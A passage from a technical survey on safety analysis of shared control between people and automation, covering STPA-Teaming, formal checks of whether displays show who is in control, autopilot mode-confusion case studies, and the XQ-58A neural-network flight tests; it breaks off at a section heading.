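| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of a loop that another needs | An uncrewed aircraft reports the result of a command that the pilot cannot see |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may give the same command | The pilot and the program can each turn an aircraft back |
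| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a power to another | The pilot gives the program control of the route |
| Dynamic authority | Powers change with circumstances | The program may choose its own route once the radio link fails |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The order of who supervises whom changes | A second pilot takes charge of the group |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or controlled equipment join or leave | A third uncrewed aircraft arrives |
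| Dynamic connectivity | Links appear and disappear | A ridge blocks the radio |

The last five are hard to show in an ordinary control structure because they change the structure while the system is running. A diagram that is correct for normal flight may be wrong once the radio fails. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore built a general control structure that includes all nine interactions, so that analysts have to consider each one.

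They also describe the structure of a relationship along seven dimensions. One is whether the controllers exchange information by sending messages, by merely observing each other, or not at all, in which case they rely on prediction. Another is whether engineers designed the controllers together or the controllers first meet in operation ("meet in field" in the slides). Engineers who design two controllers together have at least an occasion to document what each assumes about the other. When the controllers first meet in operation, each design may contain an undocumented assumption about the other that nobody was in a position to correct.

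To test the framework, the researchers sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Designers were proposing systems with all nine interactions, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems already in use. The researchers warn that the sample doesn't represent aerospace as a whole. Neogi and colleagues add that the MIT team found most of the examples while reading about teamwork, which would favour systems with elaborate teamwork. The finding is still a useful warning about where designs are heading.

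### How the combinations multiply

Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) sets out in full STPA-Teaming, a method based on the nine interactions. Analysts using it look for unsafe combinations of commands instead of single unsafe commands. They look for gaps, in which no controller exercises a needed power, and overlaps, in which more than one does. They also look for unsafe transfers of authority and for mismatches between the powers controllers hold and what the team needs from them.

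Suppose we extend the carrier example slightly, so that the operator and the program can each order a landing, an abort, both, or neither. These four yes-or-no choices give sixteen combinations, four of which show different ways things can go wrong.

| Operator | Program | How it could be unsafe | Beliefs that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no order | Gives no order | The aircraft circles until fuel runs low | The operator expects the program to land, while the program is waiting for permission |
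| Orders a landing | Orders an abort | The aircraft gets contradictory commands close to the deck | Each order rests on a different estimate of the wind |
| Orders an abort | Orders a landing | The aircraft lands on a deck that is not clear | The program has no information about an obstruction that the operator can see |
| Orders an abort | Orders an abort | The aircraft gives up its last chance to land | Each has a reason to abort, and each leaves the fuel to the other |

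In the last row the two controllers agree completely, and an analyst searching only for conflicts would pass over it.

If *n* controllers can each give or withhold each of *m* commands, they make *nm* yes-or-no choices, which yield 2^(*nm*) combinations. Three controllers and five commands give 2^15, or 32,768. Each combination might be safe in one situation and unsafe in another, so it would have to be reviewed in more than one situation, which is too much work for any group of pilots and programmers.

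The order and duration of commands add further cases. Kopeikin and colleagues ask whether one controller starts or ends a command before another starts or ends a different one. For two controllers and two commands, their table has eight such orderings. In a car, for example, nobody is steering if the driver lets go of the wheel before the program starts to steer, and both are steering if the program starts first. A dashboard light can cause the gap in steering if it comes on when the program accepts the driver's request, a second before the program starts steering. A driver who reads the light as permission to let go will then do so a second too early.

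### Examining the team before its members

To handle the large number of cases, Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction that also automates part of the search. Analysts begin with coarse descriptions of what the team does and add detail where a hazard seems possible. Neogi and colleagues describe the work as listing, refining, pruning and ranking sets of commands.

A simplified version of the algorithm shows how it reduces the number of combinations to examine. For each of the five commands, the team records only whether none, exactly one, or several of the three controllers give it. This produces 3^5, or 243, descriptions instead of 32,768 detailed combinations. If the team concludes that a description could not lead to a hazard, it can set aside every detailed combination that fits it. If a description looks dangerous, the team considers which controllers are involved. For each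 command, "exactly one" then expands into three possibilities and "several" into four.

Recording only whether anyone gives each command would reduce the number of descriptions to 32. It would still reveal gaps but would hide overlaps, because a command from two controllers would look the same as a command from one. If two controllers each command "turn ten degrees right" and the aircraft obeys both, it turns twenty. Neogi and colleagues similarly point out that refining the description with the nine interactions exposes unsafe combinations that abstraction would otherwise hide.

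Pruning can also hide an assumption. A team that deletes a row because "it does no harm if two controllers send the same command" is relying on that belief about the design for safety. The team should record the reason for the deletion with the other assumptions, so that someone who knows how the equipment responds can challenge it.

After finding an unsafe combination, the analysts look for its causes. Kopeikin and colleagues first examine the decision rules and beliefs that could lead each controller to produce its part of the combination. They then examine the collaborative interactions, and finally the causes that ordinary STPA already covers, such as faulty feedback. In the first row of the carrier table, the operator's procedure and the program's rule of waiting for permission might both be sensible. The cause would then be a misunderstood transfer of authority, with each controller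 treating the other as in charge.

### What the method added in the crewed-uncrewed case

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and reports finding causal factors that were absent from a past hazard analysis of the same system. Neogi and colleagues say the study focused on interactions between a human pilot and uncrewed aircraft carrying out shared tasks. They attribute such new findings to the refinement step, which identifies combinations that earlier analyses could not consider systematically.

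This is the most direct evidence that the extension adds something, but it is fairly weak. A second analysis of any system will probably turn up something new, especially when the analyst invented the method and knows what kind of cause it is supposed to reveal. Having another team repeat the analysis with ordinary STPA and the same amount of time would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of a second look.

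The four basic steps of ordinary STPA can also find teamwork problems. Kopeikin and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of a program that manages a fleet of uncrewed aircraft and proposes courses of action for an operator to approve. The unsafe command was an approval that came too late, when the plan no longer served the mission. The analysts traced the delay to the program updating its proposal so often that the operator kept having to review new versions.

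In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), Bishop applied the extension beyond its first case, to aircraft that must keep their communication lasers pointed at each other in flight. Bishop analyzed the system while it was still an early concept and identified scenarios involving flawed coordination as well as failed components. Leveson also supervised Bishop's thesis, so an independent trial would still be valuable.

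### Time and messages: two approaches from outside STPA

A control structure shows who may command what, but gives little information about how long anyone holds control. The Joint Control Framework adds this information by plotting episodes of control over time. A plot of the carrier landing could show the operator's opportunity to force a landing getting shorter with every failed attempt. An analyst could also measure a gap or overlap at a handoff and compare its length with the time a person needs to react. Each plot requires a sequence of events, real or imagined, so analysts would still need a way to choose which sequences to draw. A list of unsafe combinations is one source.

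*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) focuses on the messages between a person and a program. ("Left shifting" means moving an activity to an earlier stage of development.) It builds on work by LaMonica and colleagues, who modelled a person and a machine as two decision loops. In each loop, the person or machine observes, interprets what it observes, decides and acts, possibly at a very different speed from the other. Analysts draw both loops, mark every point where information crosses between them, and ask how each crossing could fail. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

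Larwood and colleagues look for the failures by examining each crossing through what they call lenses. One lens compares how the designer intended the output to be used with what the person does with it. Another contains questions about the output itself, including whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. They give the example of a light that is green when some quantity is above 50 percent and red otherwise. When the quantity hovers around 50 percent, the light flickers between opposite messages, though it is correct at every instant. A designer can prevent the flicker by making the light change back only after the quantity has moved some distance past the threshold.

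Their worked example is an invented program that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the recommendation may change too often or take too long to understand. The controller may then learn to ignore the program, or may follow its advice without understanding it. Because the same fault can lead to either response, a designer needs to guard against both.

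The human decides and the program advises there, so authority is hardly in question. The method is good for explaining why a person might misread or mistrust a program, but an analyst who used it alone could miss a case in which the program can act on its own recommendation. An analyst using STPA-Teaming would consider that possibility early, but would get less detail about what makes an answer hard to use under pressure. Larwood and colleagues present their lenses as a starting point for others to extend and don't claim to replace human factors work or safety engineering. They demonstrate the method only on a fictional system.

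### Drivers and automated driving

Drivers have shared control with their cars for decades. Anti-lock brakes and stability control override the driver's braking when the vehicle is becoming unstable, and most drivers never think of this as losing authority. Car makers have still relied on the driver's ability to control the vehicle as a main safeguard when something goes wrong. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) argues that greater automation undermines that safeguard and that engineers need to re-examine what "controllable" means when a person and a program share the task.

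The method in Monkhouse's thesis begins by breaking driving down into competencies at three levels: strategic, manoeuvring and basic control of the vehicle. For a given feature, such as a highway assistant, the analyst works out who is responsible for each competency. The resulting model of driver and vehicle serves as the control structure for an STPA adapted to shared control. The method also includes a pattern for a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe.

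Starting from the competencies that driving requires can reveal gaps that starting from equipment would miss. A diagram of sensors and actuators will include everything the program does, but it may omit a task that the program was never meant to do and that the driver has stopped doing. A list of competencies includes that task, which makes it easy to see that nobody is assigned to it.

Monkhouse evaluated the method on features with different levels of automation. Monkhouse worked alone on driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation, and analysed a highly automated vehicle with the engineering team of Oxbotica, a company that developed automated driving software. Monkhouse describes the outcome as a proof of concept and says practitioners still need to test the method in real product development. The Oxbotica study is the closest to a shared model because people who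 were building the system worked through the analysis with an outsider.

### Responsible for what a machine controls

Transferring authority may not transfer responsibility. American aviation rules hold the pilot in command, including a remote pilot, responsible for a flight however much of it the automation performs. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University, concluded that a pilot can delegate authority to a program and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for the outcome. Every such delegation therefore creates the authority–responsibility mismatch that Neogi and colleagues describe, and gives the pilot a duty to monitor the program.

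In the delivery simulation by Pritchett's group, no form of monitoring was perfect. The software generated monitoring tasks wherever one agent had the authority and another the responsibility, and these tasks increased the agents' workload and the amount of information they had to exchange. When an agent was busy, its monitoring came too late to help. Neogi and colleagues explain that this is likely in practice too, because delaying another task has immediate consequences, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing is wrong. Airlines address this by making monitoring an explicit part of the crew's work. A new kind of team may need an equivalent rule, and a control structure that merely shows feedback going to the pilot does not provide one.

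Pritchett told the audience that human operators are poor monitors, citing a 1951 report for the National Research Council. Neogi and colleagues cite the same report for a narrower conclusion, that people are poor *passive* monitors. The difference affects design, because if the trouble is long stretches of watching with nothing to do, designers can give the person an active part. They would have to take the job away only if people were bad at all monitoring. Pritchett's proposals fit the narrower reading well enough, since they call for programs to announce what they are doing and request help near their limits, and for pilots to keep flying often enough to stay skilled.

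Asking for help works only if the program can detect when it needs help. The program in the carrier example could not, because its rule produced a clear answer and nothing in its data indicated that the answer might be wrong.

Giving the machine the responsibility as well would formally remove the mismatch, but people do much work that no one has specified. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of those incidents, and in more than 45 percent of the malfunction cases no checklist or procedure existed. Without a written procedure, developers can't demonstrate that a program would respond correctly in the way current aviation standards require.

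In the harder cases, a person is responsible but can do nothing. Neogi and colleagues consider an aircraft with eight rotors that stays stable only if software continually adjusts their speeds. If that software fails catastrophically, it is unclear what the pilot could do to recover. The control structure might still show an arrow from the pilot to the rotors, but if that path runs through the failed software, the pilot loses authority just when the safety case depends on it. Even with a separate path, the pilot needs time to use it, an accurate understanding of the situation and skills that have not faded. If any of these were missing, a "pilot override" label would be false in practice.

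Designers can look for mismatches between authority and responsibility before they settle who does what. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) first derive the responsibilities that safe flight requires, without assigning them to anyone. They then compare ways of dividing these responsibilities between pilot and automation, including the safety and human factors drawbacks of each. Designers using this approach can weigh a mismatch as one of those drawbacks while changing the division still only requires redrawing a diagram.

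## Formal checks of whether a display shows who is in control

In a control-structure diagram, an arrow from a dashboard light to a driver doesn't show whether the light looks different in each situation the driver has to tell apart. To check that, analysts use state machines, models that list the states a machine can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. They write one for the automation and another for the operator's understanding of it. A program then feeds both the same events, in every possible order, and reports any sequence after which the two no longer match. Computer scientists call this exhaustive search model checking.

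The program is useful because it covers combinations nobody would think to try. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, points out that failures in human-operated systems are hard to anticipate because they can come from unexpected interactions among the parts. STPA can identify which modes and beliefs are worth modelling, and Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapt it for that purpose in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*.

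### The condition a display must meet

For each state *s* of a machine, let *c*(*s*) be the controller whose commands take effect in that state, and let *d*(*s*) be what the display reads. The display shows who is in control only if, for every pair of states *s* and *t*,

*d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*) implies *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*).

The formal condition is that no two states with the same display may have different controllers. If any two states break this rule, an operator in one of them can't tell from the display alone who is in control, however attentive or well trained the operator is. If none do, each reading corresponds to exactly one controller, and a manual could list the controller for each reading. A display that meets the condition can still mislead an operator who doesn't know that list.

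The display needs at least as many readings as controllers, and that many are enough if each controller has its own. The team also has to agree on *c*. For the "engaged" light in the earlier example, the condition uses the integration engineer's meaning, that the program's commands are reaching the control surfaces.

### Four states and one light

A hypothetical car has a steering program, one button and a light that reads only ON or OFF. When the program returns the car to manual driving, it first holds the lane and slows down for five seconds, ignoring the driver's steering, and then switches itself off.

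| State | Who steers | Light | Effect of pressing the button | What the program can do unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | OFF | The program comes on and asks for consent | Nothing |
| On, waiting for consent | Driver | ON | The program starts steering | Nothing |
| On, steering | Program | ON | The scripted return begins | Begin the scripted return where its map ends |
| On, scripted return to manual | Program | ON | None | Release the wheel and switch off |

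OFF is reliable because it appears in only one state. ON appears in three states. The driver steers in one, and the program steers in the other two. A driver who presses the button once, sees ON and lets go of the wheel leaves nobody steering. A driver who sees ON during the scripted return and thinks the program is waiting will turn the wheel and get no response.

The smallest display that fixes this has two readings, DRIVER for the first two states and PROGRAM for the last two. Engineers only have to rewire the existing lamp, which showed that the software was running, so that it comes on when the software is steering.

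That answer assumes the script is part of the steering program. If it is separate software and the team counts it as its own controller, the display needs three readings. The same decision arises for the XQ-58A's autonomy-mode status, where a neural network is one of the possible controllers.

Two readings are also too few if the driver needs to know what will happen next. DRIVER covers both the off state, in which pressing the button leaves the driver steering, and the waiting state, in which pressing it makes the program steer. A driver who needs to know the effect of the next press needs separate readings for those two states. PROGRAM can remain a single reading for that purpose, because the program keeps steering after a press in either of its states. But the scripted return ends by giving steering back to the driver, and a driver who needs warning of that needs a fourth reading. The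 smallest adequate display therefore has two, three or four readings, depending on what the driver needs to know.

An analyst can find these answers mechanically by grouping the states by controller, splitting any group whose states lead to different groups on the same event, and repeating until no group splits. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani propose a formal procedure for generating interfaces and user manuals, which must be correct for the user's tasks and as simple as possible. The procedure addresses what information an interface contains, not how it looks.

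In a related 2002 paper, Degani and Heymann gave three conditions for an adequate interface, each of which rules out one kind of mismatch between the machine and the user's model of it. In an error state, the machine is in a different mode from the one in the user's model, as when the driver of the invented car takes ON to mean that the program is steering. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user's model. The car would have a blocking state if its manual left out that the program can start the return by itself. In an augmenting state, the user expects a response that the machine will not make, such as an effect from pressing the button during the return.

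### Specifications prone to mode confusion

In 1997, Leveson and colleagues identified six features of software design that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists them as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes (those not commanded by the operator), lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. The ON light is an ambiguous interface. Rodriguez's 2000 master's thesis, which has the same title, explains that this error occurs when software produces the same output for several conditions or interprets an entry differently from what the operator intended. One of Leveson's rules is that the display must show any mode that affects how the software interprets the operator's entries. The car also breaks this rule, because its software can interpret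 the same button press differently while the light stays the same.

Leveson's group wrote its specifications in a modelling language that can record which person or computer currently supervises a controller. For instance, a flight control computer may take instructions from the flight management computer or directly from the pilot, and may have to behave differently in each case. Once the specification includes the current supervisor as a variable, analysts can check whether any display shows it.

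Rodriguez and colleagues tried the approach on the descent logic of a flight management system. They based the logic on documents for the MD-11 airliner but invented many details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. If the aircraft is too fast as it nears an altitude where a speed limit applies, the automation stops the descent and levels off. It resumes the descent when the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit. The flight mode annunciator, which shows pilots the active modes, stays the same throughout. A message that the aircraft has exceeded the speed limit appears on another screen and later disappears. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the pilot cannot tell that the mode has changed.

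This display fails the formal condition if the analyst includes only the annunciator, which reads the same in both modes. It passes if the analyst also includes the message, because the readings then differ. However, the message is about speed, and a pilot could easily fail to infer from it that the descent has stopped. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding alerts when the descent stops and restarts, but leave human factors experts to decide whether that is the right response.

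The thesis attributes part of the trouble to the original specification, which was written in plain English and did not link its parts. The definition of the overspeed mode did not mention the displays that would inform the pilot, and the display messages were defined elsewhere in the document. Rodriguez proposes a simple algorithm that lists every transition whose conditions refer to a given mode, so that designers can see which displays respond to it. Comparing the automation with the pilot's guide also showed that the two gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent.

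### A climb that nothing would stop

Leveson and Everett Palmer examined an autopilot specification by hand in a case study. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, later automated the search on the same case. The case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and armed altitude capture, the function that stops the climb at the selected altitude. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that flies the level-off and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Before the switch, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed, but now it also cancelled the level-off. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000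 feet per minute. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and then intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. This was a gap in the STPA-Teaming sense, because the captain was relying on the autopilot to stop the climb and the autopilot would no longer do so.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, its vertical mode and whether capture was armed. The model uses events such as "near" and "arrived" instead of altitudes and speeds. A third variable represents the pilot's belief. Rushby assumed the pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. This belief matches the autopilot's behavior as long as the pilot expects a level-off exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is already in its level-off mode. A search program called Murφ took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence of events that broke this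 rule.

| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a level-off | Autopilot will level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

Leveson and Palmer had also found this flaw and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby made that change, searched again, and found a new surprise. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture, but the pilot would still think it was armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might violate other goals of the design, but had not reported this consequence. Rushby corrected it, and the next search found that if a pilot pressed the capture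 button again to cancel a level-off in progress, capture would disarm but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the software ignore the button during the level-off. The final search covered all seven states the model could reach and found no disagreement.

In that last repair, the modelled pilot's belief doesn't change when the modelled software ignores the button. This assumes that the pilot knows the press did nothing, which may not be true of real pilots. Luettgen and Carreno describe another formal analysis of a flight guidance system, for which engineers, pilots and human factors experts had identified ignored crew inputs as one possible source of mode confusion.

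Rushby also tested a display. To represent a forgetful pilot, the model let the pilot's belief about capture flip at any moment, which produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but never about the result of an action. The designer can therefore claim that the light makes up for bad memory in a pilot who always reads it before acting.

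### Whose beliefs go into the model

Nobody can directly observe a pilot's mental model, so the results of a search depend on how well it models the operator. Rushby argues that a plausible set of beliefs is enough when the aim is to find bad designs rather than explain anyone's psychology. Rodriguez and colleagues took the expected behaviour from a pilot's guide and say they do not try to model human cognition. Their comparison can detect errors in how the guide describes the automation, but not mistaken conclusions that a pilot draws from an accurate description.

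In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke interviewed a user of Rolland, a robotic wheelchair, to learn how the user believed it behaved. Rolland helps its user steer around obstacles and then steers back, changing modes without announcing it. Bredereke worked out the chair's required behaviour from its program code, then described both that behaviour and the user's mental model in 1,200 lines of a notation for interacting processes. Bredereke defines mode confusion as occurring when the machine, as the user perceives it, can do something the mental model rules out, or can fail to do something the model says it will do. Changes inside the machine that make no perceptible difference do not count. An interview is better evidence of what people believe than an analyst's guess, though users may differ from one another. A team that already has operators reviewing its control structure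 could also interview them about how they believe the system behaves.

More recent work replaces the interview with a simulation. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), where HCPS stands for human-cyber-physical systems, uses ACT-R, a software model of human cognition, to generate behaviour. A learning algorithm condenses that behaviour into a state machine, and another algorithm looks for a strategy that lets the automation reach its goals with a person who behaves this way. If there is none, the designers refine the human model or change what the automation can do. Once they have a strategy, they test it against the full simulation, because the state machine leaves out detail. This test catches errors in condensing the behaviour, but not errors in ACT-R's account of people.

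In that method, the learned part is the human. When the controller is learned, such as a neural network that steers a car, analysts cannot write out its decisions as a short list of rules. They may not need to do so to check the display condition. If conventional software controls whether the network's commands reach the wheels, the model can represent the whole network as a single state called "network steering". The network's decisions matter only when they trigger a change of controller, for example through a request for the driver to take over, and the model can allow that to happen at any moment.

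Rushby's model is loose in the same way, since it lets the aircraft reach an altitude before getting near it. Rushby explains that if a model that allows too much shows no fault of this kind, a stricter model cannot show one either. However, the looser model can raise false alarms about sequences that could never happen. Such a check also would not test whether the network signals for help when it should. Leveson's group, Rushby and Bredereke all worked on conventional software, so their results don't show how well the check would work on a network in practice.

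### What a proof leaves out

Suppose engineers have repaired the invented car's light so that it is lit when the program steers and dark when the driver does. The display passes the check on the model's four states, but fails once someone adds a fifth, in which the program is steering and the bulb has failed. A dark light could then mean that either the driver or the program is steering. The original proof was correct for the states in the model, but the model left out bulb failure. With two lamps, one for each controller, a failed bulb could leave both dark. The driver still wouldn't know who was steering, but would know that the display was broken.

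The model may also differ from the machine without anyone noticing. Rushby did not know whether the specification matched a real MD-88 autopilot, and used it only to explain the method. One remedy is to derive the model from the program's source code. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a case study of a syringe driver (a pump that delivers medicine), describes earlier research that did this for infusion pumps. That research found real design problems in several manufacturers' products, even with only part of the software. It still relied on experts to guide the proof, which, according to the case study, could make the model more subjective.

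Starting from real software also makes the model bigger. Rushby expected the method to scale well, because engineers in other fields routinely search tens of millions of states. But Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, found that their first models of a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief were too large for the model checker to verify. These models represented the user's goals and tasks, the interface, the automation and the surroundings separately. Bolton and Bass had to simplify them, and each simplification added an assumption about what does not matter.

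Even a complete and accurate model would not show that anyone looks at the display. The MD-88's annunciator would probably have passed the check. Separate windows showed the vertical mode and whether capture was armed, which together determine whether the autopilot will level off. But the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the windows changed, too soon for anyone to have read them. Rushby acknowledges that the approach does not address problems of attention.

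## Case studies made before operation: an aircraft flown by a neural network, and later systems

A formal check starts from a list of the states a machine can be in, and a team preparing an unfamiliar aircraft for its first flight may not have a complete list. In 2023 the US Air Force was preparing to let a neural network fly the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. Bowers and Thomas, who wrote the carrier-landing example, applied STPA to the planned flights. Before the first flight, they found that a status indication the remote pilot relied on could read "on" when the network was not flying the aircraft.

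### Two programmes and one aircraft

Completely separate programmes developed the aircraft and the software that would fly it, and engineers combined the two only at integration. Bowers and Thomas list this separation as a safety consideration, and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the risk.

The software consisted of agents, which were neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation. They learned through deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives rewards for good results. An agent received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects, and returned a roll rate, a throttle setting and a load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight.

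Control could pass between a human pilot, a conventional autopilot and the agent during a single sortie, according to the abstract of the 2023 paper on the analysis, in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The flights would use both civil and restricted airspace, and at least one crewed chase aircraft would stay close to observe. Confusion over control could therefore endanger people even though nobody was on board the XQ-58A.

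A year earlier, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), Hobbs and six co-authors analysed a similar arrangement, in which a neural network flies an uncrewed wingman and separate software can override it.

Bowers and Thomas applied STPA to the XQ-58A after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments. Those assessments had therefore missed whatever the two found, though a second review by any method might have caught some of it.

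### Three layers of protection

The project had safeguards in the aircraft, in the software and on the ground. Command limiters in the aircraft clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range, and an automatic cut-off disabled the agent if the aircraft went beyond its speed or altitude limits. Developers had trained the agents to stay within limits, and an agent would disable itself if it exceeded them. On the ground, the remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if the aircraft passed any of the agreed abort limits. The team also received a briefing on unsafe things the agent might do.

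Bowers and Thomas treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections around it could handle every situation. They therefore did not have to explain the network's decisions, which is hard to do for such agents. Taken strictly, the assumption also means that nobody can rely on an agent's training or on the agent to disable itself. Safety then depends on the mechanisms in the aircraft and the people on the ground, which is where the analysts found the gaps.

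### Eleven days and one diagram

The analysis took eleven days, in three sessions. The first lasted four days and combined training in STPA with an analysis of the aircraft alone. The second lasted five days, included more training, and added the agent to the analysis. In the final two-day session, the team examined the agent in more detail. The team looked at how the test flights would be run and mostly left aside the internal design of the aircraft and the agent.

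The control structure had a test conductor at the top, several people below and the software beneath them. The table simplifies it.

| Controller | What it can do | What it hears back |
|---|---|---|
| Test conductor | Start or end a test point, order a recovery, keep the aircraft clear of weather and traffic | Acknowledgements by voice, and reports from the chase pilot |
| Remote pilot | Fly the aircraft, turn autonomy mode on or off, begin a recovery | Aircraft status, whether autonomy mode is on, the reason for an automatic cut-off |
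| Autonomy operator | Load the agent's task, disable the agent | The agent's status and commands, and whether it is in control |
| Agent | Command roll rate, load factor and throttle, request control, disable itself | Aircraft state and limits, and consent to take control |
| Protective functions in the flight computer | Clip the agent's commands, disable the agent, level the aircraft and hand it to the pilot | Speed, altitude, load factor and attitude |

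The entry for the autonomy operator's feedback is partly an inference. The diagram includes a yes-or-no signal for "autonomy in control". Bowers and Thomas report that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status, so the signal presumably went to the autonomy operator.

In the control structure, the agent had one way to gain control, which apparently required the remote pilot to turn on autonomy mode and the flight computer to accept the agent's request. The remote pilot, the autonomy operator, the automatic cut-off or the agent itself could then end that control. Because the change could start with any of these four, each case raises the question of how the others find out that the agent is no longer in control.

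### Commands that were safe only one at a time

The limiters checked each command separately, so they could not prevent an unsafe combination of commands that were individually within limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft can withstand a load factor of 5 when it is not rolling, but only 3 when it is rolling at 120 degrees per second. Separate limits of 5 on load factor and 120 degrees per second on roll rate would allow commands for both maximums at once, which could overstress the wings.

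Lowering the first limit to 3 would make every combination safe, but the agent could then never make a hard turn, even without rolling. A joint limit such as *n* + *p*/60 ≤ 5 is also safe but less restrictive, allowing a load factor of 5 at zero roll rate and 3 at the full roll rate. Designers who use separate limiters in effect assume that the safe region is a rectangle, and this assumption can easily go unwritten because each limit looks sensible on its own.

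The limiters also did not account for earlier commands. An agent could roll the aircraft left, then right, then further left, in growing swings, while keeping each command within its range. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres rather than excessive single commands. According to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's announcement, engineers created new mitigations for unsafe combinations after the analysis revealed the gap.

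### A cut-off with fixed limits

The team could not easily change the altitude and airspeed bounds of the automatic cut-off. Flight testers usually begin inside a small cleared envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes that engineers have approved so far, and widen it as results come in. A cut-off set to the aircraft's outer limits would not stop an agent from leaving the cleared envelope. Anyone who heard that the aircraft "disables the agent at its limits" could reasonably have thought this meant the limits for the day's test.

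The fixed bounds also made the cut-off hard to test. If bounds are adjustable, a team can set a false floor at a safe height, descend through it and see whether the cut-off takes control from the agent. This aircraft would have had to approach its real limits, where a failed cut-off would leave little margin for recovery. Bowers and Thomas recommend flexible limits and early involvement of testers in the design, because testers know they will need to move the bounds. The project needed a new mechanism to protect the cleared envelope.

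A person has to enforce the smaller envelope until a program can. The procedures required someone to disable the agent by hand if the aircraft passed an abort limit, so the remote pilot could be responsible for a task that people might have assumed the flight computer handled. The pilot would then need to know whether the agent was flying.

### What "autonomy mode" meant

The remote pilot could see whether autonomy mode was on or off, but had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. Bowers and Thomas found that the agent was not always in control when autonomy mode was on. The on/off indication therefore does not meet the formal condition for a display that shows who is in control.

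They do not list the situations in which the mode did not match who was flying, but the signals in their diagram suggest some. The mode could be on before the agent had requested control, or before the flight computer had consented. If an agent disabled itself and the mode stayed on, the pilot's display would not change. The label may have been accurate to the people who built the aircraft, since "autonomy mode" could have meant to them that the aircraft was ready to accept commands from outside software. A pilot would more naturally take it to mean that the agent was flying.

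The mistake could leave nobody making decisions if the agent has just disabled itself, or put the pilot in conflict with the agent if it is still flying. According to the 2023 abstract, the original handoff design allowed "potentially catastrophic scenarios" involving confusion over whether the human or the autonomy was in control.

The recommended remedy was to give the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. If the autonomy operator did receive the yes-or-no signal, the system already produced this information but sent it to the wrong person, or to too few people. The operator could relay it by voice, but that takes time and the operator has to remember to do it. A reviewer who asked only whether the system reported the agent's status would have found that it did. The control structure prompts the reviewer to ask whether the person who must act on the information receives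 it.

### A scripted return to the pilot

The aircraft also had a scripted manoeuvre for returning control from the agent to the pilot. The flight computer would bring roll and pitch to zero, stabilise the aircraft at its current speed and then hand it over. The designers meant to make the handoff safe by giving the pilot a steady aircraft instead of one in the middle of a turn. The abstract in MIT AeroAstro's announcement reports that the manoeuvre "introduced new unforeseen risks" but does not identify the risks or give a remedy.

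While the script runs, neither the pilot nor the agent is flying, which an on/off status cannot show. Holding the current speed is sensible after a normal test point, but if the cut-off disabled the agent because the aircraft was too slow, the script could keep it too slow. Flying straight and level could also take the aircraft towards the chase aircraft or the edge of the restricted airspace. These risks arise from designing the script as if the situation at the start of the handoff were harmless, which will often be false when someone has just taken control away from an agent for misbehaving.

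### The flight and what it can confirm

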